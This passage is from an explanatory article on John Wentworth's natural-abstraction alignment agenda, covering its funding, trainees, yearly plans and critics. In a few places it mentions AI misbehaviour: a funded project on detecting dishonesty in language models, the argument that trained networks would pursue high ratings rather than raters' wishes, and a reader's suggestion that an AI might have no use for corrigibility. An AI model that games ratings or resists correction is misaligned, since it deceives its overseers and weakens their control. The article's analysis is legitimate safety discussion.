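Oliver Habryka (2019), one of the fund's managers, gave several reasons for the first grant. Wentworth had strong references, and he had just attended a summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where his proposed research directions excited other researchers. Habryka also cited Wentworth's online writing, which several leading alignment researchers had discussed in detail. According to the project description, the work would use real-world systems for "a tight feedback loop". Five years later, Wentworth wrote that his empirical feedback loop still wasn't really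 running.

Managers were even keener on the second application. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), four of the six gave it the highest possible score, a fifth scored it lower and the sixth didn't score it. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated it, especially admired Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default*, which argues that human concepts may be natural enough for any trained model to learn similar ones. If so, there is some chance that a model would turn out aligned without much special effort. Hubinger thought this question was highly relevant to AI safety strategy, but he didn't expect Wentworth's analysis to change his mind much. He was more hopeful that the work would help people understand how models use abstractions internally.

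Hubinger added that he would have supported Wentworth even if the project hadn't excited him, because researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure". He noted that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, also wanted the work to continue. He gave a similar explanation for the $50,000 grant later that year, saying that Wentworth had consistently impressed him and was experienced enough to choose his own projects. Hubinger didn't discuss whether the tools promised in the previous application existed.

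This kind of secure funding let Wentworth drop a plan that wasn't working, which led him to the Telephone Theorem. It also meant that no funder publicly asked what had happened to the tools it had paid for. In 2023, the outside reviewers pointed out the lack of major experiments. By then, the fund had also given him $180,000 for applications.

Two other managers described the risks of independent research in the 2021 report, though they weren't writing about Wentworth. Adam Gleave set a high bar for long-term independent projects because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. Daniel Eth worried that such researchers could lose touch with the real concerns of their field, get too little feedback and have trouble getting noticed. He suggested sharing more unfinished work. Wentworth already did this, and readers found several of the gaps in his proofs, but their comments couldn't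 show whether the theory would work on a real system.

The fund published no reasons for its two largest grants to Wentworth. The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the $180,000 grant in a table of several hundred grants. In the same report, Habryka says that to set a stipend he usually started from what the person could earn in industry and took off 30%. He thought self-employed people should generally get 20% to 40% more to cover costs such as health insurance. This may help explain why Wentworth's funding rose from $50,000 for six months to $180,000 for a year, although nobody gave it as the reason.

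The $200,000 grant came when money was much tighter. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report in *May 2023 to March 2024* (2024) that the fund approved 24% of the applications that passed an initial screening, compared with 50% over the previous 16 months. The average grant was about $38,000. They discuss six grants at length, but not Wentworth's. The size of his grant suggests that the managers still thought highly of him after the critical reviews. An explanation of their reasons would have been more useful in 2023 than in 2019, because by then there was a record to assess.

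The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists separate grants of $258,000 for research led by Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by Lorell. Both grants go through Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. Twelve evaluators estimated how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, and Tallinn specified how much to defer to each evaluator. Software combined these judgements, and Tallinn could then adjust the results. The fund had awarded $330,000 of the pair's $488,000 before the process ended.

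Nate Soares, who wrote the harsher of the 2023 reviews, was one of the evaluators. The announcement doesn't include his recommendations for Wentworth or Lorell. The same round included a recommendation of $593,000 for the research programme of Sam Eisenstat, who developed condensation, which is more than Wentworth and Lorell received together. Tallinn was therefore putting substantial money into two competing accounts of how minds come to share concepts.

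Others besides Soares had more than one role. Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the long review of 2023, was a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund and helped write its report on the period of the $200,000 grant. Hubinger taught alongside Wentworth in a training programme that the fund paid for. The field was so small that funders could easily hear from well-informed critics. But the funders, critics and colleagues also shared many assumptions, so the grants are weak evidence of how an outside mathematician or neuroscientist would judge the research.

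### Training other researchers

Late in 2021 the fund began paying people to learn from Wentworth. It gave Aysajan Eziz $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with him in "solving problems-we-don't-understand". Habryka had little information about Eziz, but he considered Wentworth's research some of the most promising in alignment and thought having more people work on it was a good bet.

A larger effort was SERI MATS, now called MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. In June 2022 the fund gave it $316,000 for an eight-week programme in which Wentworth was one of seven mentors. Caleb Parikh, another fund manager, wrote that when MATS began, people who wanted to try alignment research had few opportunities beyond informal arrangements, some begun by cold email. The programme attracted many more qualified applicants than it had places. Its main drawback was that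 it didn't lead naturally to a job with a manager, as an internship might, and many participants went on to apply for grants to work independently.

Some of those grants funded further work on two projects that began at MATS, neither of which was about defining abstraction. In March 2023 four people received $167,480 for a project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems, which extended a method of searching inside a language model for a signal of whether a statement is true. The manager who assessed the application doubted that the method could lead to a full solution, but strong references from Wentworth and one of the method's inventors made him much more enthusiastic. Jeremy Gillen received $40,000 for research on AI systems that plan using a model of the world.

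The fund supported work on modularity more directly. In May 2022 it gave $125,000 to Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin and Callum McDougall, whose team Wentworth had mentored at AI Safety Camp, to study how modularity arises in neural networks. That September it gave another pair $26,342 to work on modularity "as a subproblem of Selection Theorems", in the wording of Wentworth's agenda. In January 2023 it gave Bushnaq $72,560 for two people to look for a formal definition of modularity. The three grants totaled about $224,000, more than any single grant the fund made to Wentworth.

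Teaching was part of Wentworth's plan, but it was one of the things that took time from his research in 2022. The grant record suggests that his teaching did more to bring people into alignment research in general than to add researchers working on natural abstractions.

### Lorell and the independent contributors

Lorell joined the agenda and was contributing to the Lightcone Theorem by May 2023. He and Wentworth have co-authored almost all of the agenda's main results since then. Lorell has also led some of the work, including the 2026 proof about deterministic latents. Wentworth estimated in 2024 that working with Lorell made him about three times as productive.

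Other people have contributed without joining the project. Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner supplied proofs and criticism in 2023. According to their review, *Natural abstractions*, Chan wrote the formal proof of the Telephone Theorem, Lang proved the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, and Jenner worked out how to divide the agenda into separate claims. Thane Ruthenis, another independent researcher, proposed using ideas from the agenda to build a human-readable model of the world that is separate from any AI agent.

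In 2025, Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the theorem about resampling was false, which was the agenda's most important correction in recent years. Nobody had paid them to check the agenda, though both had earlier received money from the Long-Term Future Fund for other subjects. Harwood's $11,000 grant in 2023 was for research on decision theory, including how to value bets that compound over time.

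### Why Wentworth stopped counting on other people

Wentworth explained in December 2022 how he decides what to leave to others. He thought people often fail because they plan what "we" should do when the group they mean will never follow the plan. Every step in his own plan had to be something he could do himself or something other people would predictably do anyway. For example, he could train competent people, but he couldn't plan on a large AI company becoming unusually well run.

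Under this rule, Wentworth's share of the work depends on what he expects everyone else to do. In 2022 he thought that he, Garrabrant and Paul Christiano, another alignment theorist, had all converged on roughly the same problem. But when a reader asked which of Garrabrant's work he meant, Wentworth replied that Garrabrant hadn't published much on the subject and that they hadn't caught up for a while. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a shared paradigm. Without one, he had less reason to expect other researchers to solve the problems his plan depended on, so he concluded that he and Lorell would have to do more themselves. They would still rely on others, but on fewer people and for narrower projects.

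Wentworth said this wasn't as dire as it might sound, because the results so far were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person. But he and Lorell estimated that they needed to become another three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Combined with the gain from working together, that would make them 9 to 12 times as productive as Wentworth alone. He thought this further increase was plausible, especially if they could get regular feedback from a working product.

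These are personal impressions, and nobody has a good way to measure productivity in this kind of research. The estimate also depended on the part of the work that had gone worst, since the failed image editor was supposed to provide this feedback.

Relying on other people for narrow projects has worked better. Several outsiders worked on the precisely stated conjectures behind the 2025 bounties, which they could do without accepting the rest of the agenda.

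## How the aims changed between 2021 and 2025

Wentworth has described his strategy for alignment every December since 2021, each time under the title *The Plan*. In all five versions, the first job is to understand abstraction. His views on what should follow, and on whether it will work in time, have changed:

| Version | What the AI should aim at | Chance of success | Time left before very advanced AI | Next step |
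|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Human values | Better than 50% | 10–15 years | Fast algorithms for finding abstractions, then modularity |
| 2022 | Whichever good target its own concepts can express | Slightly higher than in 2021 | 9–14 years | Algorithms based on the maximum-entropy form |
| 2023 | A good target that researchers find among its concepts | No figure | No figure | An image editor based on natural latents |
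| 2024 | Same as 2023 | Below 50% | 2–3 years, or about 10 | Another project with an image generator |
| 2025 | Same as 2023 | No figure | No figure | The next piece of theory |

### From human values to an AI's own concepts

In 2021 Wentworth wanted to build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them, which he called ambitious value learning. He wrote in *The Plan* that he chose this aim because it would be the best possible outcome. The main easier strategy he considered sound was to have machine learning systems imitate people working on alignment for a very long time. He didn't pursue it because he doubted such systems would imitate people accurately enough before AI became catastrophically dangerous.

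By the end of 2022, human values were still his long-term target, but he thought the first superhuman systems might need a different one. One candidate was corrigibility, which roughly means letting people correct the AI or switch it off. He had mostly ignored it because it looked more like a list of separate wishes than a single concept. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had tried to formalise it and found that it conflicted with maximising expected utility. He also thought an AI with human values would let people correct it anyway, since people want that.

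Two arguments from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, changed his mind. The first was that if people value being able to correct an AI, then expressing human values mathematically requires solving the mathematical problems of corrigibility too. The second was that corrigibility may also be a natural concept, because any mind that builds another mind, and knows that it makes mistakes, would want to be able to fix the result. A reader objected that an AI might teach its successor what to value, and would then have no use for corrigibility.

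Wentworth still wasn't sure that corrigibility was a coherent concept, so he didn't choose a target in the 2022 version of *The Plan*. The candidates included human values, corrigibility, doing what the user means, and imitating humans. The choice would depend mainly on which an AI could express naturally in its internal concepts.

In 2023 he turned this into a procedure. Researchers would learn to read an AI's concepts reliably, look through them for a good target, and then "retarget the search", which means making that target the AI's goal and leaving the rest of the AI alone. This last step assumes that a capable AI contains a general-purpose search process that can take any goal and look for ways to achieve it.

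The AI's concept wouldn't have to match the human one exactly. Suppose a person would score every possible outcome from 0 to 100, and the AI's concept always gives a score within 2 points of the person's. The AI chooses the outcome it scores highest. At worst, it has overrated that outcome by 2 points and underrated the person's favourite by 2, so the person loses at most 4 points, however hard the AI searches.

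This only works if the scores are close for every outcome. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth gives the example of a Soviet factory that planners judge by how many nails it makes, so it produces huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails is a good measure only while the factory makes ordinary nails. The theory of natural latents has a similar weakness. Its errors are averages over a probability distribution, so a latent may match a human concept closely on average but fail in rare situations, and a powerful search may select those situations.

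Wentworth's evidence that reliable definitions are possible comes from information theory. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signal by radio, but check only that the signal and the radio waves are uncorrelated. If the signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the radio waves reveal its square, the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper still learns 0.92 bits about the signal. If the engineers instead make the mutual information between the signal and the radio waves zero, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the signal from the waves. Wentworth wants definitions of human concepts that are equally robust.

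### The bottleneck argument

None of these changes affected Wentworth's daily work. He considers many possible plans and works on the problems that block the most of them, reasoning that these are also more likely to block plans he hasn't thought of. Someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 couldn't have known which design would succeed, but quick prototyping and a way to see the electric fields inside a material would have helped with almost any of them. He thinks understanding abstraction would be just as widely useful in alignment, and in 2023 he tried to show this for several approaches.

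The first was interpretability, where Wentworth criticized researchers for guessing which parts of a network represent a concept. Even if they found the right parts, they would still need an accurate description of what people mean by the concept. The label "tree" isn't enough, because someone then has to check that the network's concept matches what people mean by the word. He would prefer a mathematical description.

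Wentworth found the same problem in the theory of embedded agents. A program that searches a detailed physics simulation for things that copy themselves, such as bacteria, needs a rule for which differences matter, because no copy is identical down to the last atom. He guessed that defining "a copy of another thing" was about 80% of the problem.

His third case was philosophy. Some researchers think alignment depends on people getting better at working out what they want. Wentworth estimated that 60% to 80% of philosophy consists of finding precise definitions for intuitive concepts. He imagined a "pragmascope", a tool that would train a network on an environment and then identify which things in that environment a wide range of minds would recognise. It was essentially the "thermometer" he had wanted in 2021, though by 2023 he expected it to work by looking inside trained networks.

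An earlier experiment of his somewhat supports the argument. He took biologists' equations for how *E. coli* follows chemicals and searched them for a simple probabilistic model. The calculation was feasible, but the results were extremely unstable because his definition left far too much undetermined. He concluded that he had omitted constraints people rely on when they call something an agent. One may be that the variables in an agent's model have to correspond to things in its surroundings, and explaining that correspondence is a central problem of abstraction.

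The argument is weaker as a claim about alignment in general. Wentworth gave about a 10% chance to "alignment by default", in which developers reward a network for good behaviour, fix problems as they arise, and end up with a system that wants what people want. He expected the network to learn human concepts, but thought the plan would probably fail because human raters make predictable mistakes, so the network would learn to pursue high ratings instead of what the raters want. He also argued that trial and error fails when nobody notices a problem. Abstraction isn't the main obstacle in either case. By 2025 he was describing abstraction as the most robust bottleneck for plans that aren't "otherwise-doomed", so the argument depends heavily on his reasons for rejecting the other plans.

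The three approaches Wentworth examined all require someone to find a human concept in a physical system or a network, so it isn't surprising that they all get stuck on how to define concepts. He also noted that his work stayed relevant when his target changed, as he would expect of a true bottleneck. But this was a weak test, because both targets required researchers to connect human concepts to an AI's.

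The argument also gives little indication of how useful partial progress will be. In 2021 Wentworth expected even a partial understanding of abstraction to be worth far more than extra effort elsewhere, and to provide very strong interpretability tools. Four years later, the theory was much better but had produced no such tool, and the image editor had failed. Abstraction may still be a bottleneck, but solving part of the problem has so far brought little practical benefit.

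### What the 2025 update counts as known

The December 2025 version of *The Plan* calls natural latents a major "foothold" on the core problem, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. Wentworth and Lorell expected to get a little more out of them, but they were now mainly looking for the next foothold and didn't know what it would look like.

They divided the remaining work into two parts, and they expect progress on either to make the other much easier. The "territory-first" part is to study physical systems and find out why certain summaries suit them, as energy, volume and the number of particles suit a gas. The "mind-first" part is to train networks of different designs on images or video of the real world and find out what the networks all come to represent, and how.

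On the territory side, they listed several pieces as established "to varying extents". The first is the Telephone Theorem, which they now summarise as the claim that information must be approximately conserved if it travels a significant distance. This goes beyond the original theorem, which covered only the limit of an endless chain, but it's reasonable for long chains. If a one-bit message passes through 1,000 steps, the total loss can't exceed 1 bit, so the average loss per step is at most 0.001 bits. Over three steps the average could be as high as a third of a bit, so the principle is only a weak constraint over short distances.

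The second piece is natural latents, which capture all the information that travels far. Wentworth and Lorell also include two methods that build on natural latents, one for dividing a summary into parts and one for sorting things into clusters.

Wentworth and Lorell regard the mind side as much less developed. Apart from singular learning theory, their main candidate tools are natural latents, applied to the network itself as if it were a physical system, and commutative diagrams. A commutative diagram shows two routes that lead to the same result, like the two ways of finding a NAND gate's output. When they applied these diagrams to neural networks, they found some surprising approximate solutions, including "sparse activations", where only a few of the network's internal signals are active at once. They said that none of this addressed the central question of how a network represents its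 surroundings.

Ideally, researchers would find out *how* networks represent natural abstractions before knowing exactly what those abstractions are. They could then learn about the abstractions by looking inside a network trained on real-world data. This would help work around the gaps in the theory, but it requires a way to recognise the relevant structures without already knowing what they represent.

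It's also unclear which of the many natural latents a network would learn. Adragna, a fellow in an agent foundations programme, points out that the dogs in every subset of a collection also share features, and ten dogs form 1,013 groups of two or more. The commenter who criticised singular learning theory suggested that learning time grows exponentially with the size of the largest piece that must be complete before it helps. If so, a network may learn the abstractions it can build in small steps and miss others that are just as natural.

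### The missing pieces

Wentworth and Lorell listed four gaps on the territory side. One is about string diagrams, which are boxes joined by lines, as in a circuit diagram or a chart of task dependencies. They observed that nearly every technical diagram has this form, and wanted to know whether every natural high-level description can take it. They hoped for a proof that it can or, if it can't, an account of the general form.

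One commenter thought string diagrams are common because people can remember only so much at once. Methanol freezes at about −98°C, and nobody draws a diagram to explain why it isn't −96°C, because the diagram would need so many arrows that no one could follow it. People instead simulate the molecules, and they can draw the simulation's code as boxes and arrows. Another reader thought a textbook could use rules of thumb and data on other molecules to give a rougher explanation, perhaps of why the figure is −98°C and not −108°C. If the first commenter is right, a mind with a larger memory might describe the world in ways that people couldn't follow.

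The theory also doesn't specify how a network will represent a natural latent, a gap the outside reviewers had already raised in 2023. The temperature of a gas is just as natural a latent in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, so researchers can't use the theory to determine which form to look for in a network.

The last two gaps, finding high-level laws and filling in realistic details, would have held back the fluid simulator. For a circuit, one high-level law is that doubling the voltage across a resistor doubles the current. Wentworth and Lorell want to know what general rules such laws follow, and how to derive the laws efficiently from the low-level details.

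Details are difficult to generate because each region depends on its surroundings. To generate a realistic 10-by-10 block of the Ising model's tiny magnets, a program needs the directions of the 40 magnets that border it, which depend on the magnets around them, and so on outwards. The program could simulate the whole grid, but the summary was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Objections to the update

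One commenter accepted that natural abstractions exist but doubted that they include what people value. Concepts such as love and humour, and probably consciousness, may be natural only to minds built like ours. The way people revise their values as they learn and reflect also seems to depend on how human minds work. The commenter therefore thought that developers would need to describe human values to an AI indirectly, for example as what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. An AI probably wouldn't form that concept without being taught, and it isn't clear how anyone would direct the AI's search towards it.

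Another reader replied that an AI with a humanlike mind would be more likely to have human concepts but no easier to direct towards them, and that a good outcome requires both.

The objection fits Wentworth's own doubts, since he had always thought the things people care about were more likely to be natural abstractions than human values themselves were. It matters less for later versions of the plan, because researchers could choose another target, such as corrigibility. But those versions still assume that an AI's concepts will include at least one good enough target.

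The same commenter made the comparison with Aristotle's followers, who jumped from a few examples to general principles. Another agreed and compared the search for a formula for good concepts to the search for a formula for a strong economy, because they thought both a strong economy and a mind's ability to form concepts depend on a great many ideas. They guessed that at least 10,000 people in history, or perhaps nearer 1,000, had contributed as much to our understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell. The first critic strongly disagreed with this ranking and thought highly of Wentworth's broader writing about alignment, but considered his theory of abstraction probably useless.

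The comparison with the economy is a stronger objection to a complete theory of concepts than to natural latents. The theorems give a condition under which one person's concept must be present in another's model, and aren't meant to describe every good concept. That condition could be useful even if concepts have no single formula. But the plan requires researchers to find and interpret whichever concepts an AI uses, and the variety of concepts makes that harder.

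The second commenter also doubted that researchers could retarget a mind's search at all, because values are spread messily throughout it. The commenter imagined someone alone on an island for 50 years with plenty of supplies, and asked whether a small change to that person's brain could make them spend much of that time on one problem in number theory. Sooner or later the person would ask why they were working on it. Removing their ability to ask such questions would probably also ruin their ability to do mathematics, since solving a hard problem requires continually asking what is worth doing next.

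A reader replied that people can easily imagine having a different goal and make plans for it that aren't much worse than their usual ones. The reader also argued that people solve hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones, so whatever does the solving must be easy to redirect. The commenter accepted this for short periods, perhaps ten minutes, but not for decades. After several hours of thought, the commenter was somewhat more optimistic about directing a mind towards a well-defined research problem, but still doubtful.

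This disagreement is about how minds hold their goals, so understanding abstraction wouldn't settle it. In 2023 Wentworth had acknowledged that his plan assumed trained systems tend to contain a general-purpose search process. If they don't, he argued, solving abstraction would still make interpretability much more powerful. That seems right, but researchers would then need another way to change the AI's goals.

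### The forecasts so far

In 2021 Wentworth privately estimated that the plan would take about eight years, roughly three for the core concepts and five to get them working in practice, with some overlap. He expected delays, so his public forecast was more cautious. A year later he thought progress matched his private estimate or was slightly ahead of it. In January 2023 he still gave the plan better than even odds, according to the episode description for *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023), on the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy. By his private estimate, the core concepts should have been ready by the end of 2024. In December 2025 he and Lorell were still looking for the next core concept, and the theory hadn't yet worked in practice.

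He had also expected the field to agree on its main questions and tools within about five years, or at least to have a workable framework himself. In 2022 he estimated a 40% chance that most alignment researchers would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks within one to two years. He lowered his odds in 2024 mainly because he had lost that hope.

Morgan S, a writer in the field, has since described it as having a standard outlook, but a different one. *Prosaic AI alignment* (2026) traces this outlook to a 2016 essay by Paul Christiano, who argued that researchers should prepare for advanced AI that involves no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Work in this tradition has become increasingly experimental and doesn't require a theory of abstraction first, so much of the field is trying to work around Wentworth's bottleneck.

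His forecasts about AI itself were more mixed. At the end of 2024 he thought the excitement about OpenAI's new reasoning models, o1 and o3, was probably overblown. If so, he expected AI that could improve itself without human help to be about ten years away, and he thought an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, was likely within a year or so. If the excitement was justified, he thought two to three years was more likely for such AI. No winter came in 2025 or 2026, which is some evidence for the faster scenario. A reader of the 2025 update suggested a scenario between the two, in which progress is steady and such AI is about five years away.

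Wentworth had said since 2021 that he would change strategy only when advanced AI was 18 to 24 months away. He would then stop developing theory and build the best system he could from what he already understood. In his faster scenario, that point would have come between December 2024 and mid-2026. He considered that scenario less likely, and in December 2025 he and Lorell still planned to work mostly on foundations until very late.

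They had a further reason to continue. If time is short, people will have to hand some alignment research to AI, and Wentworth thinks the main obstacle will be people's limited understanding of the problem. He compares them to a client in a comedy sketch whom a better expert wouldn't help much, because the client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink.

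The 2026 proof about deterministic natural latents supports Wentworth's point that people have to know what to ask for, but it also shows how much AI can do once they know. Wentworth and Lorell had already stated the conjecture precisely, and a proof checker could verify whether a proof was correct. Language models then took about a month to produce a proof that people had failed to find for more than a year. Most of the gaps on the 2025 list aren't yet stated precisely enough for a proof checker.

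In January 2026 Gretta Duleba (2026), who had previously managed communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began working full-time with Wentworth on natural abstractions. She found that a few hours of his explanations gave her about a week's worth of material to study, and that he had never properly written down much of his thinking. This may be partly why outsiders have found his confidence hard to assess. She planned to publish some of the material that year. Wentworth released the 2023 and 2024 versions of his plan in the last three days of December, and no 2026 version had appeared by early December.
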